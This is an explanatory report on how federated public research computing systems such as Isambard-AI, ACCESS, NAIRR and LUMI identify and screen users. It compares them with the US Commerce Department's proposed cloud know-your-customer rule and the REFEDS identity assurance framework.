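# Customer screening and misuse checks on federated public research computing

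## What federated research computing is and what customer screening means

Federated research computing is shared academic computing in which separate institutions run the machines, vouch for the users and review the projects under common rules. A researcher at one university can use a supercomputer at another with their home university's login, because the institutions agree to rely on one another's checks. The term covers national supercomputers, research clouds that offer virtual machines on request, and grids, which pool the computers of many universities and laboratories.

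Customer screening is best known in banking, where banks must identify each customer, assess the risk the customer poses and keep records of both. This duty is called know-your-customer, or KYC. Governments have proposed, and in part adopted, similar duties for companies that rent out computing power, because a customer can use rented machines to attack a network or train a dangerous AI model. For example, the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud providers run a written KYC procedure called a Customer Identification Program. Public research systems also check their users, but several institutions divide the work.

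### From university login to running job

Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, is a convenient example because its operator, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), publishes every step of getting access. Suppose a doctoral student at another British university wants to train a model on Isambard-AI.

The student's supervisor applies to an outside body for an allocation, a fixed amount of computing time granted to an approved project. Most applicants respond to a call for applications from the UK government and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. Start-ups can apply to Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, and Bristol's own permanent academics can apply to a smaller university scheme. BriCS, the computing site, runs the machine and decides whether a user may run jobs on it, but it cannot grant extra hours or move a project's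 end date, according to its *Applying for Access*. Once the project is approved, a common website, AIRRPortal, automatically sets up accounts, storage and permissions, within seconds according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*.

The supervisor is now the principal investigator, which BriCS has renamed Project Lead. This is the researcher who applies for an allocation and answers for the people added to it. Only the supervisor can invite members to the project, and they cannot delegate this power. Under BriCS's *Managing awards and projects*, a supervisor who adds the student confirms that they have done the required due diligence and accepts responsibility for what the student does. The allocating body limits who can be invited by approving a list of e-mail domains, which it takes from the people named in the original application. Private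 addresses such as Gmail are allowed only in exceptional cases. Most additions then go through automatically, but staff review a small number, normally within 72 hours.

Once the invitation is sent, the student opens the BriCS portal and chooses the university login. The portal sends the student to MyAccessID, a login proxy operated by GÉANT, the organisation behind Europe's shared research network. A login proxy is a central service that receives logins from many institutions and passes them to computing sites in one format. MyAccessID sends the student to their own university's login page. The university is the home institution, which employs or enrols the researcher and confirms the login. Its login service, the identity provider, sends MyAccessID confirmation that the student has signed in, along with a few details such as name and e-mail address. This works because the university belongs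 to an identity federation, a group of institutions that accept one another's logins under shared rules. A service called eduGAIN links the national federations. Some home institutions check people better than others, and a scale of identity assurance levels expresses how much confidence an account deserves.

MyAccessID establishes only who has signed in. The computing provider decides what that person may do, according to MyAccessID's *FAQ*, written after a workshop in December 2025. The BriCS portal therefore uses the e-mail address to link the university's confirmation of the student's identity to the supervisor's invitation. It compares the address from the university with those on its active projects and rejects anyone without an exact match. If the supervisor invited the student at a readable alias but the university registers a standardised address, the login fails, and only the supervisor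 can fix this.

On first login, the student must accept the access terms, an acceptable use policy and a privacy policy. BriCS's *Setup* guide explains that the portal stores the date and time of acceptance. The access terms are an agreement between the University of Bristol and the student's university. According to BriCS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the address on the account shows "that this institution is accepting liability for the actions of that person". A student who graduates must therefore leave the service unless the university grants them visiting or honorary status and continues to accept liability.

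The remaining steps are technical. The student picks a permanent username, obtains a signed certificate for connecting to the machine and submits a job to Slurm, the program that queues and starts jobs. Slurm starts the job only if the project has enough node hours left, and no job may run longer than a day. One node hour on Isambard-AI equals four hours on a single graphics processor (GPU). BriCS charges the hours to the project, and every project member can see in the portal how many hours each colleague has used in a month.

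For users without a university login, BriCS creates accounts on a separate service that it calls the identity provider of last resort. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sign in with the institute's own credentials.

### The main systems

Bristol's arrangements are part of the UK's AI Research Resource, which offers computing time on Isambard-AI and on a smaller machine, Dawn, at the University of Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia processors and opened in July 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. It ranked 15th and Dawn 117th in the November 2026 edition of TOP500, a world ranking of supercomputers. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, cites a government-commissioned evaluation which found that 43 universities had run 414 projects on the two machines.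 Access is free for researchers, small companies and start-ups. DSIT (2026), the UK's science and technology department at the time, says the planned expansion of the resource by 2030 is at least twentyfold.

In the United States, ACCESS helps researchers use supercomputers and research clouds that the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds at universities around the country. According to ACCESS's *2026-06-01* meeting notes (2026), the awards that pay for ACCESS end on 30 April 2027, and the NSF intends to fund the essential operations for one more year while they pass to a successor. The NSF had not yet announced the successor at the time.

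The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives American researchers and teachers access to AI computing, data and models. About 900 research teams and educators used it in its first two and a half years. The pilot is now becoming a lasting programme. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes a five-year, $35 million NSF award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center for a permanent operations centre. NSF expects the centre to coordinate the providers and run a single national portal.

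NAIRR also shows that public and commercial computing overlap. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft's Azure cloud alongside university machines. At least two reviewers read each proposal. A committee with a member from every provider then matches the successful proposals to machines, and the chosen provider onboards the researchers itself, which takes one to three weeks. A project that passes an academic review may therefore run on a company's servers. The UK programme seems to have moved the same way, since the government added a "cloud access call" to its guidance page, *AI Research Resource* (2025), in July 2026.

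The European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a legal and funding body. It had procured twelve by June 2026, including Europe's first two exascale systems, which can perform a billion billion operations a second (EuroHPC JU, *Two new EuroHPC systems join TOP500*, 2026). LUMI-AI is due to succeed one of the twelve, LUMI in Finland. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* page lists a 2026 decision approving the choice of tender for the new machine.

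More organisations approve projects on LUMI than on Isambard-AI. EuroHPC allocates half of LUMI's computing time, and the countries that helped pay for the machine allocate the other half under their own policies, according to LUMI's *Get Started* page. Generally, a national or European allocator creates the project and invites the principal investigator and members. The allocators work independently of one another and of LUMI's central support team, and the training text *Support* (2024) warns users that there is no single place to take all their questions.

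Grids are older and more loosely organised. EGI is a federation of computing centres, mostly European, that serves many sciences. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid links well over a hundred centres that store and analyse data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. A physicist gets access to such a grid by joining a virtual organisation, a research collaboration that manages its own members, rather than by applying to each centre. Sites grant access to the collaboration as a group. The collaboration does much of what the principal investigator and the allocator do in Bristol, and a centre may run work for thousands of people whom its staff have never individually approved.

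### How a commercial cloud differs

A company such as Amazon or Microsoft that sells computing time directly to a customer holds nearly all the records on that customer. It signs the contract, takes the payment, keeps whatever proof of identity it asked for and logs the use of its machines. A regulator who wants to know who ran something can ask one company. For Isambard-AI, the same records are held in several places.

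| Record | Commercial cloud | Isambard-AI, for a university user |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Provider and customer | University of Bristol and the user's own university |
| Payment | Provider | None, since the time is free to the user |
| Proof of identity | Provider | Home institution |
| Purpose of the work | Often no record | Allocating body, in the project application |
| Choice of who gets access | Customer | Principal investigator, within the allocator's limits |
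| Log of jobs and hours | Provider | BriCS |

Commercial cloud providers do not always know their users directly. A provider whose customer is a large firm often knows little about the firm's employees, because the firm manages their accounts, and a reseller can stand between the provider and the customer. The provider also has no general reason to ask what a customer wants the machines for. Applicants to the academic system must explain this every time, because computing time is scarce and they have to compete for it. However, the academic system has no payment records to show whose money is behind an account, which is information that commercial screening relies on heavily.

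### Three separate duties

Proposals to regulate cloud providers tend to run together three duties that call for different information.

The core of KYC is establishing which real person or organisation is behind an account. In the academic system, the home institution is best placed to do this, and the computing site receives the result without the evidence.

Misuse screening means checking a project or workload for harmful purposes. Verifying identity isn't enough, since a properly identified professor can run a harmful project. The allocating body knows what applicants promised to do, while the site can observe what their jobs do. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) limits users to work consistent with the approved request, and it allows the principal investigator, the site and the bodies that grant access to suspend any user. Someone still has to compare a job with its proposal to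 confirm that they match.

The last duty is to report large training runs, so that a government learns when someone is building a very capable AI model. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. The site matters most for this duty because its records show which processors a job used and for how long. Its staff may know nothing about the model, however, and processor hours alone do not show whether a job trained a model or simulated a protein.

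### Why shared tasks help, and where they leave gaps

Dividing the work makes sense for several reasons. A university has usually taught or employed the person it vouches for, which is better evidence of identity than a scanned passport sent to a stranger. It also has its own reasons to close an account when somebody leaves. Computing sites don't have to run guest accounts for thousands of outsiders. And while a cloud customer may need only a credit card, an impostor here needs a university account, a supervisor's invitation and a place on a project that reviewers have approved.

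Those layers protect less well against account theft. The invitation and the approved project are both tied to the university account, so a thief who takes over an existing member's account gains both. An additional login step at the computing site helps. For Dawn, the University of Cambridge's *PI Dawn Access* guide requires a one-time code from the user's phone as well as the university password.

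Delegation also puts legal duties on people with few means to carry them out. ACCESS makes principal investigators responsible for vetting everyone they add, attesting that each ACCESS account belongs to the intended person, and ensuring that no user falls under a federal research security prohibition. A bank would give this work to a compliance department, whereas ACCESS gives it to a professor who may know the new student well but know little about the prohibitions.

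The rules also differ between machines, even within a single programme. On Isambard-AI in Bristol, only the principal investigator may add people, whereas on Dawn in Cambridge, co-investigators may do so too. If a government told the AI Research Resource to screen new members, the instruction would therefore apply to different people at the two sites. Tracking a research group's total computing time is also difficult. A group may have time on LUMI from its national allocator, more from EuroHPC and a third award elsewhere. These awards are recorded separately, and none of the bodies involved is the obvious one to add up the hours.

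When something goes wrong, the parties have to quickly combine the records each holds about the user. In the procedure MyAccessID describes, the principal investigator or the computing provider responds first, then refers the case to the home institution, MyAccessID or both. The provider can immediately block the account and preserve the logs, but it will often need the home institution's login records as well as its own to learn whether the account's owner or someone with a stolen password was responsible.

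## What the proposed rules would ask of a cloud provider

The Commerce Department's proposal originated in Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to counter foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them for an attack and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. The order required the department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. It did not cover the training of AI models.

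Egan and Heim (2023) later adapted the idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposing that the US government require compute providers to run KYC checks. Building one of the most capable models takes a great deal of computing power. A provider can cut off rented computing at any time, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip it has sold. They wanted the checks to apply only above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time, so that most customers would be unaffected.

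In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added AI to the planned cloud rules. It required the department to make providers report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks, and to make foreign resellers of American cloud services verify their own customers. The January 2024 proposal was meant to carry out both orders.

Two months after the proposal, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) published *Governing Through the Cloud*, which would give cloud providers a larger role in regulating AI. Providers would secure the systems they host, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules. A large cloud company could do all of this itself, but federated research computing splits these tasks between several institutions.

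The Commerce proposal also dropped the threshold in Egan and Heim's scheme, so its identity checks have no minimum amount of computing. A provider would have to check a foreign customer who tries out one small virtual machine as well as one who rents a thousand GPUs, although it could adjust its methods to the risk. The threshold would have helped universities more than any other part of the scheme, because academic systems have many small users and a threshold set for frontier AI would exempt nearly all of them.

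### The provider's duties

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, published the proposal as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means renting out basic computing resources on which customers run software they choose.

Under § 7.302, every American provider would need a written Customer Identification Program suited to its size, products and risks. If a French engineering firm asked an American cloud company for an account, the company would first have to establish whether the firm and its beneficial owners were "US persons", a legal category that determines who needs checking. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. Because the firm is foreign, the company would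 have to collect prescribed details, including an address and a means of payment, and verify the firm's identity before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was.

The written programme must also cover failed checks. The provider has to decide in advance when it will refuse an account, what restricted use it will allow while checks continue, and when it will close an account it cannot verify. It also needs a way for genuine customers to correct mistakes.

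The provider then keeps the identifying details, a copy or description of any document it relied on, the results of other checks, and a note of how it resolved any discrepancy. It must hold these records for at least two years after the account closes or is last used. BIS wanted investigators to be able to find the customer if they suspected that an account was hosting an attack.

Section 7.304 would also require the provider to certify each year how it verifies foreign customers and detects malicious activity. The certification would explain how the provider would identify a large AI training run, which § 7.308 would require it to report. It would also state how many customers the provider has, how many foreign accounts remain unverified and when each of those accounts will be closed. The provider would have to attest that it has updated its verification programme for new threats and tracked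 every failed verification. The department could require the provider to hand over the written programme within ten days, request an audit and seek civil or criminal penalties. Section 7.306 would offer an exemption to providers with an approved programme against abuse.

Section 7.303 covers foreign resellers, meaning foreign persons who open an account with an American provider to resell its service. The department would regulate them through the provider, which would have to ensure that each reseller has its own identification programme and submit the reseller's certification every year. If the provider learned that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

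These duties fit a company that does the checks itself or can drop a business partner that does them badly. An American computing site that relied on university logins would have to certify checks made by many institutions it does not control. A university's confirmation might count as one of the "other methods", since the proposal leaves the choice to the provider. BIS also asked whether it should refer to the digital identity guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, which would have given sites a common measure. But the proposal expressly allows a provider to adopt another company's programme only if it purely resells that company's service, which universities that accept one another's logins do not do.

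The two-year rule raises a similar problem, because the period starts when the account at the computing site is closed or last used, but the home institution holds the evidence of who the person was. If the university deletes a graduate's records before the two years end, the site may be left with only a name and an e-mail address.

### Whether a public research system is covered

Under the proposed rules, only a US person can be a provider. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the definitions, which count any organisation formed under American law as a US person and have no exception for universities, charities or public bodies. The rules could therefore apply to the university supercomputers and research clouds that American researchers reach through ACCESS. They would not treat the University of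 Bristol or LUMI's operator in Finland as providers.

A service can qualify as an IaaS product even if nobody pays for it, because the definition includes "complimentary or 'trial' offerings". The proposal defines a transaction as any transfer of value, and a grant of several thousand GPU hours clearly has value. Computing sites also record those hours in detail, as a commercial provider would.

Under the proposed definition, users of an IaaS product must be able to run software that the provider has not chosen for them, and they typically control the operating system. A research cloud that provides virtual machines closely fits this definition. On a conventional supercomputer, researchers run their own programs, but the site controls the operating system and decides when each job starts. The word "typically" means the definition could still cover a supercomputer, though its operator, unlike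 a cloud operator, could argue that it doesn't.

The definitions of customer and account, however, give reason to doubt that the rules would cover free research computing. A customer is someone who "contracts with an IaaS provider" to create or maintain an account, and an account is a "formal business relationship". A scientist who wins computing time in a peer-reviewed competition doesn't obviously have a business relationship with the site. BIS's introduction to the proposal describes servers offered "for rent or lease". A free allocation would also have none of the payment details that the rules require.

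BIS's cost estimate suggests that it had only companies in mind. It counted about 25 core cloud providers in the United States. For its upper estimate of 1,837 providers, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, while acknowledging that most of them probably do not resell cloud services. It did not add universities or national laboratories, even though it wanted the widest plausible range.

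The proposal probably would not cover a free allocation on a public supercomputer, but the wording is too loose for an operator to rely on that. Accepting terms of use can create a contract even without payment, and a department that wanted to include academic systems could read "business relationship" broadly. A university that also sells time to companies would be in a weaker position, because it would be an ordinary provider to those companies and would need a programme for them anyway.

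If the rules covered a public system, its operator would have to decide who the customer is. Under an arrangement like Bristol's, where the user's university makes an agreement with the host university and accepts liability, the obvious customer is the user's university. An American site would then check institutions rather than individuals. Another American university would normally count as a US person, and the site would not have to verify the researchers who used that university's account. But if each researcher makes a contract by accepting the terms at first login, each researcher is a customer.

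The original order, Executive Order 13984, supports more extensive checks. It requires the rules to set out how to verify any foreign person acting as a "lessee or sub-lessee". That wording could cover people who use computing through somebody else's account, although it is an awkward fit for researchers who pay nothing for access.

Grids would be harder to classify. The proposal's definition of an entity includes an association, a "group" and even a "subgroup", so a virtual organisation of physicists might itself be the customer. An American grid site could then verify the collaboration and the people who control it, and leave the collaboration to verify its thousands of members, which would suit the way grids work. But the proposal requires an entity to name the jurisdiction under whose laws it was formed, and a scientific collaboration may have no legal existence of its own.

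### Who counts as foreign

The proposal requires providers to verify only foreign customers. It defines US persons broadly, including citizens, lawful permanent residents, organisations formed under American law and anyone in the United States. The examples below assume that the rules cover an American research system and that each user counts as a customer.

| User of the American system | US person? | Identity check required? |
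|---|---|---|
| Indian doctoral student living in Illinois | Yes, because of location | No |
| The same student, joining while still in India | No | Yes |
| American citizen employed in Oxford | Yes, because of citizenship | No |
| Permanent US resident on sabbatical in Paris | Yes, because of residence status | No |
| French physicist working at CERN | No | Yes |

Most foreign students and staff on American campuses would therefore be exempt from the checks. The definition sets no minimum stay, so a visiting scholar would be exempt from the day of arrival. A collaborator abroad would need checking even after working with an American professor for twenty years. Screening by location makes some sense in a rule against attackers operating from other countries, but it is a poor guide to which researchers are a risk.

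The definition also leaves unclear whether a trip abroad turns an exempt user into a foreign customer. If the student in Illinois spends the summer in India and keeps using the account, they are no longer located in the United States. The proposal calls for periodic checks that customers' information is still accurate, but it doesn't specify how to treat travel. A research system would need a rule for this because academics travel a lot.

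Even with the exemption, sites would have to work out which of their users are US persons. A provider must use reasonable diligence to establish the true identity of anyone who claims to be one. A university login confirms that someone belongs to a university, not that they are a US citizen, a permanent resident or physically in the country. The site would have to ask everyone about their status or establish it another way.

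The proposal is inconsistent about whose details a provider would have to collect. BIS's explanatory notes describe collecting the minimum set of details from all prospective customers and verifying only the foreign customers, but Section 7.302 itself requires those details only from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. For a system with mostly domestic users, the difference could be thousands of records.

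### When public programmes pass on commercial cloud time

The proposal clearly applies to the companies that supply a public programme's commercial cloud time. It is unclear who their customers are and whether any intermediary counts as a reseller.

NAIRR's arrangement with commercial partners is the simpler case. Suppose Microsoft donates time on Azure, NAIRR's committee matches a project to it, and Microsoft onboards the researchers itself. Microsoft is then the provider, and the donated time is a complimentary offering. The customer is whoever accepts Microsoft's terms, which could be the researcher or the university. The National Science Foundation is not a reseller, because it helps choose the project but never holds an account that it passes on. Microsoft would have to establish whether the customer was a US person, and the academic review would not replace that check.

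CloudBank is an NSF-funded service that gives researchers access to several commercial clouds and manages their accounts and billing. Whoever holds the main account with the cloud company and passes part of it to researchers would probably be a reseller, because the definition depends on offering the service to a third party and has no profit requirement. The proposal treats an American reseller as a provider, so the reseller would need an identification programme, though it could use the cloud company's by agreement. It would also be responsible for establishing which researchers are foreign. If a foreign firm held the main account, the cloud company would have to supervise that firm under § 7.303.

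A university that buys a single cloud account for its own staff is probably just a customer, because employees doing university work are not really third parties. That changes if it gives part of the account to a partner institution abroad, because BIS's notes lift the exemption for an American customer's account when the customer resells "a portion of the Account" to a foreign person. The definition of a reseller requires only that one party offer the service to another, so a laboratory could take on a reseller's duties by sharing computing time with its collaborators, even if no money changes hands.

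Public programmes outside the United States could be affected in the same way. The UK's AI Research Resource now has a call for cloud access. If a British public body opened an account with an American provider and distributed the computing time to British researchers, it would be a foreign reseller. It would have to verify most of those researchers to an American standard, and the provider would report on the body's programme to the US government every year. The same researchers could use Isambard-AI without these requirements, because the University of Bristol runs the machine itself.

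### Responses to the proposal

BIS took comments until 29 April 2024. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm companies, internet users' privacy and ultimately national security. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, accepted the goal but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would not work.

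In an earlier BIS consultation, held in 2021, some respondents argued that capable attackers would know how to get around identity checks. Others reported that cloud companies had no common practice for identifying customers, although most asked for an e-mail address and a means of payment. Academic systems already require more than that, at least from ordinary users.

Feldgoise and Dohmen, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks as an important step despite their limitations. They advised BIS to delay the monitoring of AI training until allied countries had agreed to similar rules. Their comment comes from a university but is about national security policy, not running academic computers. Any comments from university computing centres or research networks would be in the public docket, DOC-2021-0007.

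A little evidence suggests that university IT departments were not following the proposal closely. Their American association, EDUCAUSE, regularly comments on federal rules. Its *Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda Highlights* (2025) covers cyber incident reporting, the protection of sensitive government information and website accessibility, but not the identification of cloud customers. However, the article covers only a selection of regulatory issues, and it appeared more than a year after the comment period closed.

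### Status in late 2026

The identification rule is still a proposal. The government's 2024 regulatory agenda scheduled a final version for that December, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but none was issued that month. On 20 January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110.

The revocation weakened the legal basis for only part of the proposal. The duty to report AI training and the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers verify their customers both came from the revoked order. American providers' duty to verify foreign customers comes from Executive Order 13984, which remains in force. A March 2026 notice on govinfo extended the underlying national emergency beyond 1 April 2026 and listed Executive Order 13984 among the measures addressing it. The department could therefore still finalise the identity checks without a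 new order. It might also justify some duties for resellers by citing the words "lessee or sub-lessee", although these would be easier to challenge than duties based on the revoked instruction.

There is little sign that it plans to do either. The law firm's summary of the spring 2025 agenda lists the proposal as neither expected nor withdrawn. The proposal is also missing from the list of long-term plans in the firm's 2026 summary. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* names three main projects for BIS: new export rules for AI technology, a process for copper tariffs and looser controls on drones. Summaries and priority lists leave things out, so the proposal is best described as dormant, as the department may not have formally dropped it.

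Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists a planned rule with a similar title, "Cloud Computing Products and Services". That rule concerns cloud services supplied by companies with ties to foreign adversaries and would not require American providers to identify their customers.

The list also contained a separate plan, which BIS had proposed in September 2024, to have companies that develop advanced AI models or own large computing clusters report directly to the government. Cloud providers would not have to work out what their customers are training, but the plan would not identify the many smaller customers that the January proposal was aimed at.

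The most recent rule to affect cloud customers is an export control. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for use in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Data centre operators that use such chips now have a reason to identify their customers, even without a Customer Identification Program.

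## How a researcher's identity is checked and passed on

Staff at a computing site in a federation rarely see a researcher's passport or employment contract. To form the reasonable belief about identity that the Commerce proposal requires, the site would have to rely on information from the researcher's university.

Universities usually have good grounds for vouching for a researcher's identity. *eID assurance model suitability assessment* (Van Dijk, Kuba and colleagues, 2025) reports that EU labour law obliges personnel departments to check employees against national identity documents, and that students submit official documents when they enrol. However, few universities tell other organisations what they checked. A computing site may receive the same kind of message about a professor whose passport the university inspected and about a guest who only gave a name.

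### The REFEDS Assurance Framework

REFEDS, an international group that writes common rules for academic identity federations, has published a vocabulary for describing these checks, called the Assurance Framework. Version 2.0 (REFEDS, 2023) has three parts, which cover whether an identifier belongs to only one person, how the institution established that person's identity, and how current the information about their role is. The descriptions apply to individual accounts, so a university can describe a professor's account differently from a visitor's.

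An identifier counts as unique if it represents one person, the institution can contact that person, and it is never reassigned. If "jsmith" were reassigned after one John Smith left, a new John Smith could gain access to the earlier one's supercomputer account. An institution may reuse one common type of identifier, which looks like an e-mail address, if it announces that it does so and waits at least a year before each reuse. REFEDS advises sites to close or unlink accounts that users with these reusable identifiers have left idle for a year.

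Identity proofing is the check on who the person really is. The framework has three levels, and each includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Evidence | How the institution checks it | What it must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None; people state their own identity | Confirms that the applicant is a human being who controls the contact details given | When it did the check, and at what level |
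| Medium | A valid, nationally recognised document, or a documented statement from an authority the institution recognises | Judges that the evidence looks genuine and appears to belong to the applicant | Also which details it validated |
| High | The same kinds of evidence | Also inspects any security features and confirms the identity with a trusted source | Also at least one validated detail that uniquely identifies the person |

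For the medium level, a personnel officer must check that a new researcher's passport is unexpired and that the photograph matches the researcher's face. For the high level, the officer must also examine the passport's hologram or chip and confirm that the identity exists. The officer can confirm this with the authority that issued the passport, through the records of a bank, school or utility company, or with a person who has already passed the high-level check. The rules are stricter if the researcher applies online and never meets staff, even by video. The medium level then also requires confirmation from a trusted source, and the high level requires comparing the photograph on the document with a live image of the researcher.

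Many universities could reach the medium level with checks they already make. Internet2's *RAF Implementation Guide* (2021), written for American institutions, suggests using the identity checks made for the federal employment form I-9 and by campus card offices. The high level is less common. A login guide from KIT, a German technical university, describes the profile that includes it as "very difficult to achieve". However, KIT assumes a check against a government database, which is only one of the options REFEDS allows.

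The REFEDS record-keeping rules fit the Commerce proposal less well. At the medium level, an institution has to record that it validated, for example, a name and a date of birth, but not the name and date themselves. No level requires a copy of the passport, and REFEDS leaves the retention period to local rules. The proposal's two-year rule covers a copy or description of every document the provider relied on.

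An institution can send a separate value, local-enterprise, if the person's account meets the standard for access to the institution's own critical systems, such as those that manage spending or personnel data. This is useful evidence that the institution trusts the person, because a university that lets someone handle its payroll bears the loss if it has misjudged them. But the value does not show whether anyone looked at an identity document, so a site that had to explain its checks to a regulator would have little to describe.

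The last part of the framework, freshness, covers roles such as student or staff member. An institution can promise that its login service will reflect a change of role within 31 days or within one working day. This period starts when the university updates its records, not when the person leaves. Some universities let graduates keep student status until the end of the next semester, and a personnel office may enter departures late. The framework also doesn't require the university to close the account. A graduate may therefore still have a valid student login months later, even if the university promises to reflect changes within one working day.

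An institution decides for itself whether it meets the criteria and sends the corresponding values. It must also meet some general conditions, such as trusting the login service with its own systems and responding promptly to problems. Values sent under version 1.0, which institutions may still use, are harder to interpret because that version took its proofing levels from three outside standards, and a site cannot tell which one a "medium" is based on. Version 2.0 has a single set of criteria and an extra value that shows the institution is using that version.

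### Why the strength of the login is separate

Identity proofing checks who a person is, but that check may have taken place years ago. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, checks whether the same person is signing in today. A university may have examined a professor's passport carefully and then protected the account with only a password. Someone can also register an account under a false name and then secure it with a hardware key.

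Ziegler, Stevanovic and colleagues (2021), in *Making Identity Assurance and Authentication Strength Work for Federated Infrastructures*, explain that REFEDS deliberately separated identity assurance from authentication strength so that sites could combine them according to risk. A site can take proof of identity from one organisation and a strong login from another, provided the two are securely linked. Some research services only need to recognise the same user each time and don't need to know their legal identity.

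REFEDS also bundles its values into two profiles, Cappuccino and Espresso. Cappuccino combines a unique identifier, medium proofing and role information no more than a month out of date. Espresso raises the proofing to high. Ziegler and colleagues suggest pairing Cappuccino with a good password and Espresso with multi-factor authentication. Espresso itself does not cover how the user signed in, so a site that wants a second factor must request it separately or, like Cambridge with Dawn, run its own extra login step.

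### What a login message contains

When the doctoral student from the first section signs in to use Isambard-AI, the university's identity provider sends a signed message to MyAccessID. GÉANT's list of details that an identity provider must release includes the person's e-mail address, name, identifier, affiliation (their role, such as student or staff) and home organisation. GÉANT's *Attributes Requested From IdPs in eduGAIN* explains that many connected services use affiliation to decide who gets access. The list also includes assurance, which was to become mandatory on an undecided date in 2022.

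Stanford University is an example of an institution that sends a full assurance statement. Its card office checks government-issued identification before issuing a campus card. According to Stanford's *eduPersonAssurance* page, the login service sends the values "low" and "medium", along with the Cappuccino profile, for anyone with a valid card, and only "low" for everyone else. It also sends values for a unique identifier and monthly freshness for all users. Stanford releases this information to a recognised group of research services in the American federation, subject to approval by the official responsible for the data. Other services have to request it, so they could receive no assurance information about a researcher whom Stanford had checked properly.

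The login proxy checks that each login message contains the required details, converts them to a standard format and rejects logins that lack them. The check is needed because eduGAIN does not require institutions to release any minimum set of details. According to MyAccessID, many British universities send only an opaque code for the user or no consistent details at all. GÉANT says the proxy also gives each user a persistent identifier that is the same across every connected service, which helps two computing sites recognise the same person. The proxy doesn't routinely examine identity documents. Identity verification and multi-factor authentication are available only as pilots.

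The computing site can confirm that the message came from the proxy unaltered. It cannot see the passport, find out who inspected it, or tell a careful university from one that overstates its checks. If the assurance value is missing, the site also cannot tell whether the university skipped the check or did it without reporting it.

The site learns of changes to a user's status only when the user next signs in. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that the common login protocol cannot recheck that status during a long computation. This matters less on Isambard-AI because no job runs for more than a day.

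### How many institutions send assurance values

eduGAIN connected 6,202 identity providers in 83 federations at the end of 2025, according to GÉANT's *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator* (2026). The best figures on how many send proofing levels are older and cover only some of them. They come from LUMI, whose operators tried to make the information compulsory.

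LUMI's access rules required medium or high proofing and an identifier that the institution never reassigns. *Accessing LUMI will require secure identities from institutions*, a notice from the Danish federation WAYF, warned that from 1 March 2023 LUMI would block accounts without exactly the right values. Puhuri, which manages access to LUMI for most participating countries, told identity providers that their users would otherwise need external verification, at extra cost and effort.

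Most identity providers were not ready. *The journey to knowing your users* (Adomeit, 2023) reported that about 15 percent of the European identity providers the project tracked were sending medium or high assurance. LUMI moved the deadline to later in the year, and the share rose to 23 percent. The counts appear to be 27 of 187 identity providers at first and 88 of 393 afterwards. These institutions were already involved with MyAccessID, so the share across eduGAIN was probably lower.

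More than two years later, van Dijk and colleagues still described support for the framework as poor. University identity systems are often older than the framework and rarely store the information it calls for. Universities seldom rely on other institutions' logins, so they have rarely needed that information themselves. Adomeit adds that administrators struggled to turn version 1.0's requirements into practical instructions, and that supercomputing has too few users to get a whole university to act.

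WAYF proposed that a university could comply with less work by checking only the few people who needed LUMI, marking their records and programming its login service to send the right values for them. This would work just as well for a legal duty that covered only large allocations, since the university wouldn't have to re-examine tens of thousands of students. But somebody at the university still has to know who the supercomputer users are, and the staff who run the login service often don't.

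### What happens to users without them

A site that requires identity assurance must offer another way to provide it, or it will turn away properly checked researchers because of their university's software. LUMI's operators built an alternative route through eduID.se, a Swedish login service. That route may not be permanent. A 2026 draft of LUMI's access guide lists passport-based vetting as currently unavailable and directs users to alternatives that exist only for some countries.

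CSC, the Finnish computing centre that hosts LUMI, already has a procedure for checking the identity of people who use Roihu, its national supercomputer. CSC's *Strong identification*, updated in October 2026, sets medium as the minimum level of identity assurance. Most users with a Finnish university login already have it, but visitors and people on open online courses may not. Anyone below medium can reach high by using a phone app that photographs their passport and reads its chip. They can also sign in through a Finnish bank or with Mobile ID, an identity service on their phone.

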